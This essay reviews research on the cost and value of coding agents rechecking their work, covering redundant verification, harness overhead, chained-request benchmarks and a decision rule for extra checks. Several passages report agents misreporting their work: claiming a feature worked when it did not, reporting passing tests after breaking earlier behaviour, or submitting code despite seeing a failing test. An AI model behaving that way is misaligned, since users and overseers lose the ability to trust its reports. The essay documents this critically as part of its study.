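Software can easily count reruns of a test, but it's harder to detect when an agent rereads a file to confirm what a test already showed. To find these cases, Weinberger and Hozez used a language model as a judge to read the traces (the reasoning that models write as they work) from 2,801 runs. All of these runs used open-weight models because Sonnet 5's reasoning text isn't available.

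The judge counted redundant verification alongside other kinds of waste, and had to support each count with a quotation from the trace. In one run, after the tests passed, GLM-5.2 wrote that it would go through all the criteria and reread the file to confirm. The judge wasn't shown which prompt the agent had received, so it couldn't expect more checking just because an agent had been told to be certain. This blinding was imperfect because models sometimes repeat their instructions. One trace contains "absolutely confident", a phrase from the certainty prompt.

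Weinberger and Hozez compared the judge's counts with labels a researcher made by hand, also without seeing the prompts. The two differed by at most one on 84.9% of the items. This tolerance is generous, because a difference of one can move a run into another row of the table below. They also tried a second model as judge. On the items that mattered most, including redundant verification, the two judges' agreement was between 0.55 and 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts are good enough to compare large groups of runs, but I wouldn't trust them for a single run.

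### What heavily rechecked runs cost

| Redundant checks counted | Runs | Median cost (clean run = 1) | 95% interval | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.03 | 6 |
| 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 1.44–1.58 | 8 |
| 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 2.01–2.67 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15.13–21.06 | 15 |

The success rate didn't rise with the number of checks, staying between 86% and 97% at every level. Runs in the bottom row took about three times as long as clean runs, and even their lower-quartile cost was ten times the median cost of a clean run.

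The 213 runs in the bottom row make up only 7.6% of all runs but about half of the spending, based on the average costs that Weinberger and Hozez report. A developer would therefore save more by catching these wasteful runs than by removing one surplus check from each of the others.

The costs don't include the discount for cached text, which cut the actual bill by about 61% across the main benchmark. They were also small, because the tasks were short and most of the models were cheap.

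The judge found at least one redundant check in 43% of the runs it read. A program that detected only repeats of passing tests found none in 94% of all runs. The two figures cover different sets of runs, but the gap suggests that much of the rechecking consists of rereading files or going over settled points in the model's reasoning, which a harness wouldn't stop by blocking repeated tests.

### Instructions that ask for certainty

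Weinberger and Hozez compared the plain prompt with a certainty prompt, which told the agent to "re-verify the change repeatedly" until it was "certain beyond any doubt". The task, model and harness were the same. The certainty prompt added a median of one redundant check and one test run, and 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed. Calls after success rose on all six open-weight models. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times.

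It's not very surprising that agents check repeatedly when the prompt tells them to. The prompt also kept the instruction to stop when the tests passed, so the agent had two conflicting stopping rules. This experiment can't separate the effect of asking for certainty from the effect of ordering repeated checks. The exact wording of the certainty instruction seems to matter little, since all four rewordings increased the amount of reasoning on every model in a three-model follow-up.

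Another prompt told the agent to think very deeply and to verify its reasoning repeatedly at every step. With this prompt, models wrote about twice as much reasoning, but the judge found no more verification in it, and the number of tool calls hardly changed. Models may respond to "verify your reasoning" by writing more and to "verify the change" by running more tests. A prompt that just restated the task at length had almost no effect on cost, so prompt length wasn't the cause.

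The certainty instruction had a larger effect on Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, multiplying the model's output by 4.1 and the cost per successful task by 2.7, again without cache discounts. The trial was small, with one run per prompt on each of six tasks, and the 95% interval for the increase in output runs from 1.4 to 8.6 times. Still, the cost increase, which is far below eighteen times, is one of the few figures that isolate the cost of a prompt that causes rechecking.

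### The harness matters too

In Claude Code, 52% of tool calls were test runs, compared with 22% in PI.DEV, where agents used more of their calls to read files. Claude Code also took 2 to 7 times as many turns on the same tasks. Success rates were similar, but each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code.

Much of that gap comes from things other than checking. Claude Code sends 16,000 to 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while PI.DEV sends 1,100 to 1,600. On a task that takes half a dozen calls, this fixed text can easily be longer than everything else in the context. Some of the extra turns came from models and harnesses working poorly together. In the worst cases, GLM-5.2 ran into permission problems in Claude Code and made 77 to 79 failed calls in a run.

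The pairing of model and harness may also explain part of the heavy testing. The open-weight models connected to Claude Code through translation software and made about 2.6 times as many calls as Sonnet 5, which connected directly. But Sonnet 5 still cost about 15 times as much per success in Claude Code as in PI.DEV, so unfamiliar models don't fully explain the price gap.

The gap is probably narrower on larger jobs, where the fixed text is a smaller share of the total. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what an engineer's token spending measures, cites research in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses with the same model and review process.

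How much money an agent saves by lowering its effort can depend on the harness's default settings. Weinberger and Hozez built a controller that lowered the model's effort setting (how much it thinks and acts) when a task seemed to need less. On five tasks designed to provoke waste, the controller cut Sonnet 5's costs by about 19% in Claude Code and 75% in DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek Harness, as they configured it, used heavy reasoning for every ordinary request, so there was more to cut. All 15 runs with the controller in DeepSeek Harness still succeeded.

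### How much of the eighteenfold gap comes from checking?

Weinberger and Hozez assigned the prompts but not the number of redundant checks. They sorted finished runs by what the judge had found in them, so the runs with redundant checks might also differ from the clean ones in harness, model or task difficulty. A long run also gives an agent more chances to recheck something, so redundant checks may be partly a result of a run's length as well as a cause of it.

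The figures in the table suggest that something else is involved. A run with six tool calls needs about seven calls to the model, counting the final message, and a run with fifteen needs about sixteen. Suppose both runs start with the same instructions and add the same amount of text at each step. Resending the history makes later calls larger, but the longer run would still process only 5.7 times as much input if the starting instructions took up no space, and less with realistic instructions. That leaves a factor of at least three that the number of calls doesn't explain.

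The harness may explain the gap. PI.DEV sends about 10,000 tokens of fixed text over seven calls, while Claude Code sends about 290,000 over sixteen. If most of the clean runs used PI.DEV and most of the heavily rechecked ones used Claude Code, the fixed text alone could produce a gap of this size. This is a guess, because Weinberger and Hozez don't report how the runs at each level divide between the harnesses, but it would be easy to test with their public data.

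Experiments that assign the amount of checking find much smaller effects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of making agents check their work, with seven models on two coding benchmarks. A plain instruction to run the result, inspect it and fix any faults kept the cost between 0.93 and 1.08 times the baseline. Harness designs that rejected the agent's claim to be finished and sent it back to work cost 1.48 to 1.76 times the baseline. Unlike the certainty prompt, these methods were meant to find real faults, and none asked for endless checking. The results therefore don't rule out a larger effect when checking gets out of control, but they make it unlikely that ordinary checking multiplies costs by eighteen.

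The direct cost was lower still in a study of harder tasks. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Within each stretch between two edits, they counted every run of a test except the last as a repeat. Agents repeated tests on 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. But the repeats made up at most 5.4% of the average task's cost, and less than 1% in Claude Code, which wasted the least overall.

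Many of these repeats followed failures. Hu and colleagues found that some agents didn't know how to run a project's tests, some had lost part of the test output, and some kept returning to the same diagnosis. On one issue, an agent ran the same test eight times and got the same missing-module error each time. These agents had no passing result to recheck, so they need a different remedy. A note explaining how to run the tests might have prevented seven of those eight attempts, but it wouldn't stop an agent from rerunning a test it has already passed.

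The 5.4% and the eighteenfold gap are compatible because Hu and colleagues counted only the cost of the repeated actions, while Weinberger and Hozez compared the full cost of the runs in which redundant checks appeared. The true effect of the checks probably lies between the two, because a repeated test also adds text to the context and may lead to more reasoning. When Hu and colleagues applied measures to reduce repeated work, the total cost generally changed by more than the cost of the repeated actions did.

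Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a judge mark text that seemed unnecessary, such as restatements and repeated lookups. To test whether it was waste, they deleted it from the history partway through a run and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through made no difference to the share of tasks solved. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, deleting text after the first turn lowered the share from 75.3% to 65.6%, though later deletions caused no such drop. A judge can evidently identify text that an agent doesn't need, but it sometimes marks text that mattered. Weinberger and Hozez's redundancy counts haven't been tested this way.

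Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive, which sells software that finds wasted spending on cloud computing and AI, including coding agents (PointFive, 2026). According to PointFive's *AI Research* page, Hozez is a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and the two lead the company's research arm. The company gains from evidence that agents waste a lot of money. However, Weinberger and Hozez registered their plans in advance, published their data and reported several results that don't help a sales pitch, including a trial in which adjusting effort during the run brought no benefit.

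### Cost per successful task

Weinberger and Hozez judge efficiency by the cost per successful task, which is the average cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. If a run costs $0.20 and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $0.25. Adding a final check that raises the cost of a run to $0.23 and the success rate to 95% lowers the cost per success to about $0.24. If the check raised the cost of a run to $0.30 for the same success rate, each success would cost about $0.32.

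A check lowers the cost per success only if it multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the cost. Easy tasks are therefore a poor place to look for useful checks. In one large comparison from this benchmark, agents with the plain prompt succeeded 96.5% of the time, so even a perfect check would have multiplied the success rate by only 1.036. Any check that added more than about 3.6% to the cost of a run would have raised the cost per success, however many faults it caught.

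For a harder test, Weinberger and Hozez took 25 issues from SWE-bench Verified, each needing changes to at least two files, and ran Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on them in Claude Code at three effort settings. Higher effort increases thinking and actions of all kinds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The total costs in the table are calculated from the reported cost per resolved issue.

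| Model and effort | Issues resolved | Total cost | Cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, low | 12 of 25 | $21 | $1.76 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 19 of 25 | $44 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet 5, extra high | 17 of 25 | $51 | $3.00 |
| Opus 5, low | 17 of 25 | $13 | $0.75 |
| Opus 5, high | 18 of 25 | $34 | $1.89 |
| Opus 5, extra high | 16 of 25 | $58 | $3.62 |

By this measure, low effort is best for both models. But raising Sonnet 5's effort from low to high resolved seven more issues for an extra $23, or about $3.28 each. Someone who would otherwise spend an hour on each issue would gladly pay that. Because the measure is the average price of a success and doesn't include what a success is worth, a cheap agent that fails half the time can score best.

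Opus 5 at low effort is the clear choice here, since it resolved 17 issues for less money than any Sonnet run. The small differences in the table are weak evidence. When Weinberger and Hozez reran ten Sonnet tasks on which two effort settings had given different results, both settings resolved six of them.

### A prompt that limits the work

One of the 18 prompts was meant to prevent waste. It instructed the agent to start with the failing test and the most likely files, and to open others only when the evidence required it. The agent was then to make the smallest sufficient change, run the relevant tests and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria were met.

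On Weinberger and Hozez's held-out tasks, this template roughly halved the amount of reasoning GLM-5.2 did and left it about the same for the other five open-weight models. The judge found no loss of diagnosis or final testing. The savings may have been small because the plain prompt already named the file and told the agent when to stop. A vaguer request would leave more reasoning to cut, but it would also make telling the agent to stop early riskier.

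That risk showed up in a later trial with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In one task, the request was ambiguous, and a requirements file elsewhere in the project settled what it meant. Three of five runs with the template failed the hidden tests, compared with none of the five with the plain prompt. In the failed runs, the agent passed the tests it could see and stopped without reading the requirements file.

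With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If three of the ten runs were going to fail whatever the prompt, all three would fall in the template's group one time in twelve. But the explanation is convincing, because an agent that opens other files only when the evidence requires it may never see the evidence that it has misunderstood the request. Weinberger and Hozez recommend keeping the template for well-specified tasks and adding an explicit instruction to look through the project when the request is incomplete or ambiguous.

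### Earlier work on overthinking

Before anyone counted redundant checks this way, researchers had studied a different kind of excess, overthinking. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defined it as relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent might keep planning without acting, issue several commands at once without waiting for the results, or give up because it has convinced itself that nothing will work.

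"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because a model that understands a project poorly might both deliberate longer and fail more often.

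Overthinking in this sense is nearly the opposite of over-verification, since the agent tests too little. In Cuadron and colleagues' example of a run that should score 0, the best score, the model keeps retrying similar configurations and waits for feedback each time. An agent that reran a passing test six times could therefore also score very well.

OpenAI's o1 overthought less at high reasoning effort, with an average score of 2.43, than at low effort, where it averaged 2.77. (The low-effort score is described as 35% higher in the paper's text, but these averages differ by 14%.) At high effort, o1 resolved 29.1% of the issues for $1,400, compared with 21.0% for $400 at low effort. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score resolved 27.3% for $800.

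Weinberger and Hozez found almost no correlation between success and any kind of waste they counted, but their agents failed so rarely that there was little variation in success to explain. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) used a broader notion, over-reasoning, and tested agents on mathematics problems and on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Over-reasoning was associated with more tool calls and more runs that hit the token limit, without a matching gain in results, while too little reasoning was associated with wrong or incomplete answers.

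Later studies also found that cost varies considerably between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs on a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises research showing that accuracy peaks at a moderate cost, and that the extra tokens in more expensive runs go to repeated file views, retry loops and work after the agent already has a passing solution.

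## When extra checking pays

Redundant checks did not improve the success rate on Weinberger and Hozez's easy tasks, where agents rarely failed. On harder tasks, agents fail more often and still report the work as finished. Another check is then more likely to help, especially if it can find new evidence, if something other than the agent's judgement decides the result, or if a missed error would have serious consequences.

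### Mistakes that agents don't notice

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one request, start it from code that people wrote, and test the result once. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each agent handled every request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the result, and the next request arrived even if the code had failed.

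On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of its chains. Small failure rates add up over a long job. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each request right has a 36% chance of getting all twenty right.

Cuadron and Gupta examined what the agent had done before 300 failed and 300 successful submissions from an earlier version of the experiment. It had run tests in nearly every case. Its last test run had passed before 78% of the failures and 73% of the successes, so a pass was no sign that the work was right. In at least 43 of the failures, the agent's own output had listed a failing test that also failed in the hidden grading, and the agent submitted the work anyway. Another check would have added little in those cases, because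 the agent had already seen the problem.

One chain shows how an agent can test carefully and still be wrong. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels written above a function, to turn functions into commands. Two of them also had to create a command when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. Because the decorators were new, GPT-5.6 concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote the two decorators that had worked alone so that they no longer did, tested the combined form, and reported that all 41 application tests passed. Two hidden tests from request 8 then failed.

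GPT-5.6 would not have found the fault by rerunning those 41 tests. It needed to test a decorator used alone, but it had already dismissed that case as unimportant. Similarly, in 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, the agent met the new request in full but broke something that had worked before.

### The page that nobody clicked

A screenshot can mislead an agent in the same way. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent running on Claude. After the agent redesigned the app's festival pages, the code compiled, 543 automated tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine, so Meiklejohn accepted the change.

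When Meiklejohn opened the live site, the banner at the top was a solid black rectangle, the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks, and half the page didn't match the design. According to him, the agent had built the page, looked at a screenshot and called it done.

A single click would have revealed the dead cards, but more screenshots wouldn't have, since a dead card looks the same as a working one. The black banner is harder to explain, because it should be visible in a screenshot. Either the agent misread its screenshot or the fault appeared only on the live site, and Meiklejohn doesn't say which.

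He also keeps a log of the agent's notable failures, with 22 entries for the first week he describes and 34 for the second. In about half of them (11 in the first week and 16 in the second), the agent had claimed that something worked and he found that it didn't. He added 52 automatic guardrails over those two weeks, each in response to a particular incident, but the share hardly changed. The log covers one developer and leaves out the times when the agent was right, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But it's useful evidence against the idea that agents mostly err by checking too much.

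### What an outside verdict adds

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how much an agent could repair when told it had failed. After a failed request, they sent a message saying that external verification had failed and that the agent should fix the work and resubmit it, without hinting at what was wrong. In one round, continuing the same conversation, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their failures. Cuadron and Gupta describe this as a third to a half, which slightly overstates the result. Restarting the agent on the same broken code without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from telling the agent it had failed.

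They then repeated the bare message to two of the models after every failed repair, for up to eight rounds.

| Round | GPT-5.6: failures repaired so far | Gain (points) | Kimi K3: failures repaired so far | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | – | 31.1% | – |
| 2 | 38.1% | 8.1 | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 44.3% | 6.2 | 48.2% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 47.6% | 3.3 | 52.6% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 49.8% | 2.2 | 54.1% | 1.5 |
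| 6 | 52.2% | 2.3 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 53.0% | 0.9 | 57.6% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 53.9% | 0.9 | 58.7% | 1.1 |

The first round repaired three in ten of GPT-5.6's failures, while the eighth repaired about one in fifty of those that remained. Some decline is expected because the easy faults get fixed first, but the later rounds also used many model calls. Failures that GPT-5.6 repaired took a median of 16.5 calls. The 430 or so that it never repaired took an average of 88 calls each, or about 38,000 in total.

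Naming the failing tests worked much better than repeating the message without names. With the names, GPT-5.6 repaired 46.4% of its failures in one round and Kimi K3 repaired 46.8%, roughly what three rounds of the message without names achieved. It is therefore worth saying what is broken when the developer knows, but there is little reason to send the same message a fifth time when they don't.

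The agent's memory of its own work seems to matter too. In a fresh conversation, one round of the bare message repaired only 17% of failures for Opus 5.5 and 13% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The table covers different models, so the comparison is rough.

When each failed request except the last was followed by one message and one repair in a fresh conversation, the average share of whole chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. A correct verdict is worth the extra calls only if the agent can act on it, and the models differed widely in how much they gained. GLM-5.3's completion rate rose from 46.4% to 68.6%, while its median number of calls per chain rose from 560 to 684. GPT-5.6's completion rate rose only from 45.7% to 46.8%, while its median number of calls rose from 299 to 355. If cost is proportional to calls, the cost per completed chain fell by about 17% for GLM-5.3 and rose by about 16% for GPT-5.6.

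For every model, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Who can give the verdict

Cuadron and Gupta's checker was a set of tests that came from the projects' own developers and were hidden from the agent. It always correctly showed whether those tests passed. Few people who use an agent have a checker like this, and the obvious substitute is a second model.

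That substitute did badly. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and on average they judged 53% correctly. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Liu's second-model reviewer, which read full records of simpler lookup tasks, did better, so the result may depend on how much the reviewer can see and how subtle the faults are. Still, a reviewer that reads the same request and code can easily make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code.

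A person who runs the program is in a better position, even if they can't read the code. Meiklejohn found the dead cards by tapping on them.

An unreliable checker also sends correct work back to the agent. Cuadron and Gupta had the checker reject some correct submissions at random on 100 of the chains, which shows fairly directly the harm in making an agent recheck work that is already right. The table gives the percentage of chains completed.

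| Model | No checker | Perfect checker | Rejects 1 in 10 correct submissions | Rejects half of correct submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 64 | 64 | 53 |

A single false alarm rarely did harm. It used a median of six to eight model calls, and the agent broke working code less than 2% of the time. But at the highest false-alarm rate, the needless rounds used about a third of all calls. The agents almost never replied that the work was already correct. In about 97% of the needless rounds, they changed something and resubmitted code that still passed.

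The agent kept the same conversation throughout those runs. Agents that received a false alarm in a fresh conversation broke working code more often. When the checker rejected one in ten correct submissions, this happened in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. Sending finished work to a new agent for another check is therefore riskier than asking the agent that did the work.

### Asking the agent to audit itself

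Self-audits are easier to add than outside checks, since they need only a longer prompt. According to the news item *Adding Verification Steps to AI Coding Agents Made Them Worse*, developer Krzysztof Dudek ran 29 experiments with Claude Opus and the coding tool Cursor on four software projects. Seven added self-checks, such as compulsory audits or rereading the requirements. Four of the seven scored below the baseline of 1.82 out of 10. The worst, which made the agent reread code whenever certain patterns appeared, scored 1.4.

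These experiments give some reason to doubt that self-audits help, but they don't establish that self-audits make the work worse. If self-checks made no difference, four or more of seven experiments would still fall below the baseline half the time by chance. The baseline of 1.82 is also close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room to measure harm. The article doesn't give the number of runs behind each score or explain who did the scoring, and its statement that every self-audit backfired doesn't match its own count of four in seven.

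Dudek's observations about which rules agents follow are more useful. Agents almost always followed rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a database table has row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see. They followed rules that called for judgement, such as whether a part of the program needed to validate its input, only 30% to 70% of the time. Only automatic checks outside the agent reliably caught missing work.

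His explanation is that an agent simplifies a long specification and then completes the simpler version. When the same agent audits its work, it checks against that version and finds nothing missing. GPT-5.6's decorators fit this account well. The agent had dropped one case from its idea of the task, so none of its tests covered that case.

### Checking against a record

An agent can get better evidence without outside help if it has a record of what happened. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores are higher when the player finishes levels in fewer moves, relative to people playing for the first time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of an agent built on Codex on the benchmark's 25 public games.

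The simplest version kept written notes on how each game worked. A second also wrote a program that simulated the game. A third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The last version added a verification tool that replayed every recorded move in the simulation and compared the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell. A mismatch meant the agent had a rule wrong, and the check used no moves in the game.

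The table gives average scores out of 100, with costs in brackets. Costs are in millions of "cost tokens", which weight cached and fresh input by their price relative to output.

| Model and effort | Notes only | Simulation | Simulation, simplified | Simulation, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
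| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The version with verification scored highest and cost the most in all four rows, at 1.8 to 3.3 times the cost of notes alone. It led the runner-up by 0.6 to 6.8 points. Each agent played each game only once, so the smallest leads could be chance, but coming first in all four rows probably isn't. The lead can't all be credited to verification, because this version also received templates and other helper programs.

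A developer with a fixed budget might have done better to spend it on higher effort than on verification. With GPT-5.5, notes alone at extra-high effort scored 72.5 and used 68 million cost tokens, while the verified version at high effort scored 65.6 and used 205 million.

The verification agent's lead over the notes-only agent followed no clear trend as the models improved. At extra-high effort, it was 13 points with GPT-5.4, about 2 with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model on which Rodionov later ran updated versions of both agents. At that effort level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification agent scored 99.0 and finished all 183 levels, while the notes-only agent scored 92.3 and left five unfinished. At maximum effort, both finished every level, scoring 98.8 and 96.0 respectively. The verification agent still used about three times as many cost tokens, 103 million against 31 million.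 The games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of these near-perfect scores may reflect training on the games.

Verification also did not stop an agent from getting stuck on a wrong idea. In one game, the version with verification, running on GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, scored 4.8 and left five levels unsolved, while the version with only notes scored 90.6.

### Large systems and untested edits

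Agents have far more to get wrong in very large projects. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks in well-known software such as Python and Kubernetes. The average project had 2.4 million lines of code, and the agent worked from a design proposal of about 5,000 words. The best combinations completed 14% of the tasks.

Verification already used an average of 26.4% of uncached input tokens, more than any other activity except searching for the right code. The share was 23.5% while agents wrote their first solution and 36.6% while they made repairs after a failed check.

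Yet many agents submitted work they hadn't properly tested. Peng and colleagues examined the failed runs and divided the blame for each among its apparent causes. They attributed an average of about 14 failures per 100 tasks to poor verification across the 28 combinations. In every combination, the main verification fault was not testing the work at all.

In other failures, the agent tested its work, edited it again and submitted it without another test. With DeepSeek V4 Flash in one harness, this accounted for about 6 failures in 100 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, about 15 in 100 came from repairs that the agent never tested. The last edit may have broken something, so a test after it isn't redundant. A harness that only limits the number of test runs could block that test.

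These figures show which mistakes appeared in failed runs, but not whether a test would have saved them, since an agent that skipped testing may have been far from a working solution. Peng and colleagues attribute a larger share of failures, about 31 in 100 tasks, to agents not finding all the code they needed to change. When the researchers added a list of the relevant files and interfaces to the request, Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 34% of the tasks instead of 14%, at about the same cost of $15 per task. An agent that has misunderstood the scope of a job may well benefit more from better information at the start than from extra tests.

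### Errors that later work depends on

Catching an error is also more valuable when the error would make later work fail. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, the agents' own code was nearly as good a base for the next request as the developers' code, provided it had passed the hidden tests. When it hadn't, the next request failed far more often. This is partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' code.

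Agents seldom fix such errors later. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. Once an error was fixed, the next request succeeded about as often as it did on code that had been correct all along.

The best time for an extra check is just before somebody builds on the work. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run the program or try the new feature before making the next request. The last change in a job has less need of an extra check if the user will see any fault at once and can easily ask for a correction.

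Meiklejohn accepted the change before looking at his festival pages. Over the next hour he sent five messages reporting faults, each after the agent had said the previous fix was complete. It then took five more sets of changes, including one that reversed the original redesign, to deliver what the first set should have.

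## The value of one more check

An extra check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and resources it uses. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers worked out most of the theory for this comparison decades before coding agents existed.

### The rule

Suppose an agent has finished some work and could check it once more. The decision depends on four numbers:

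- *q* is the chance that the work still has a defect.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the defect, if there is one.
- *L* is the net loss avoided by finding it, meaning the harm it would do if it stayed, less the cost of repairing it now.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including the tokens its output adds to later calls.

The check helps only if there is a defect and the check finds it, which has a probability of *q* times *d*. So the agent should check again only if

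$$q\,d\,L > c$$

*L* is smaller when repairs often fail. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failures in the first round after learning of them. If a defect would do $5 of harm and the agent repairs 30% of the defects it finds, *L* is at most about $1.50, unless warning the user about the unrepaired ones also has value.

A check that finds nothing makes a defect less likely. By Bayes' rule, the new chance is

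$$q' = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

The fraction is the chance that there is a defect and the check misses it, divided by the chance that the check finds nothing.

The table uses invented figures to show how this works. The work starts with a 30% chance of a defect, each check finds 80% of defects and costs $0.40, and every check so far has found no defects.

| Check | Chance of a defect beforehand | Expected saving on a $5 fault | Expected saving on a $5,000 fault |
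|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $1.20 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 7.9% | $0.32 | $316 |
| 3 | 1.7% | $0.07 | $67 |
| 4 | 0.34% | $0.01 | $14 |
| 5 | 0.069% | under $0.01 | $2.74 |
| 6 | 0.014% | under $0.01 | $0.55 |
| 7 | 0.0027% | under $0.01 | $0.11 |

A cosmetic fault that would cost $5 justifies only one check, because a second would cost $0.40 and save $0.32. A $5,000 fault justifies six checks, only five more for a fault a thousand times as costly, because each clean result divides the odds of a fault by five.

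By the same rule, the agent should stop once *q* falls below *c*/(*dL*), which is 10% for the $5 fault and 0.01% for the $5,000 one. Wald developed the standard statistical method of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester updates the odds between two hypotheses, which for an agent are that the work is defective and that it is correct. Testing stops when the odds pass an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Running a fixed number of checks is less efficient because the number doesn't depend on how clear the early results were.

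### False alarms

A check can also reject correct work, and then somebody has to investigate. If *f* is the chance that the check rejects correct work and *F* is the cost of each false alarm, the rule becomes

$$q\,d\,L > c + (1-q)\,f\,F$$

Three of the models that reviewed code for Cuadron and Gupta rejected 41% to 58% of correct implementations. Suppose a check rejects 41% of correct work and each false alarm costs $3 to investigate. For the $5 fault, the first check saves an expected $1.20 but now costs $1.26, so it isn't worth making. Later checks are even less worthwhile, because the expected saving shrinks and a growing share of the alarms are false.

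### When another check adds nothing

The six checks for a $5,000 fault are justified only if they are independent, so that each has an 80% chance of finding a defect that all the earlier ones missed. If a test always gives the same result on the same code, running it again after a pass can't find anything. Then *d* is zero, so the expected saving is zero however large *L* is, and repeating the test is never worth the cost.

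Tests that fail partly by chance are an exception. Suppose a test fails on 60% of runs when the code is broken and on 5% when the code is correct. If the chance of a defect starts at 30%, one pass lowers it to 15% and a second pass lowers it to 7%, while a failure on the first run would raise it to 84%. The second run gives information, though less than a reliable test would.

Most checks fall between these extremes, and *d* for the first check doesn't show where. One check might miss a random fifth of all defects, while another might always catch four of five equally common kinds of defect and always miss the other. After one clean result, both leave a 7.9% chance of a defect. Repeating the first check is still worth $316 on a $5,000 fault, but repeating the second is worth nothing. In the second case, a different check that found half of the remaining defects would be worth $197. An agent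 with money for several checks should therefore vary them, for example by clicking on a page after looking at a screenshot of it.

### Checks that can't change the decision

Information has no practical value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to computation in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book, *Do the Right Thing*. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. Yaxin Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter of the book, says a program should stop computing when the time needed outweighs the gain or when the result can't make a difference.

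Some of Cuadron and Gupta's agents ran checks of the second kind. They saw a relevant test fail and submitted the work anyway, so running the test had no benefit.

An agent that can decline a job has another reason to skip some checks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a memory that may be false, check it first, or decline to act and take a fixed penalty. Checking is useless if the result wouldn't change the agent's choice. This happens when the stakes are low enough that the agent should act even if the check contradicts the memory. It also happens when the stakes are very high and the check is so unreliable that the agent should decline even if the check confirms the memory.

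For example, suppose the fact has a 30% chance of being false, the check gives the right answer 80% of the time and costs $0.40, and declining costs $10. The paper's model implies that one check is worth its cost only if acting on a false fact would lose between about $17.50 and $97. The agent should act without checking below that range and decline without checking above it. With a perfect check, the range would have no upper limit, because a confirmation would make it safe to act at any stakes. The $5,000 fault in the table justified six checks because the agent had to deliver the work anyway and could keep making independent checks.

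### Looking one step ahead

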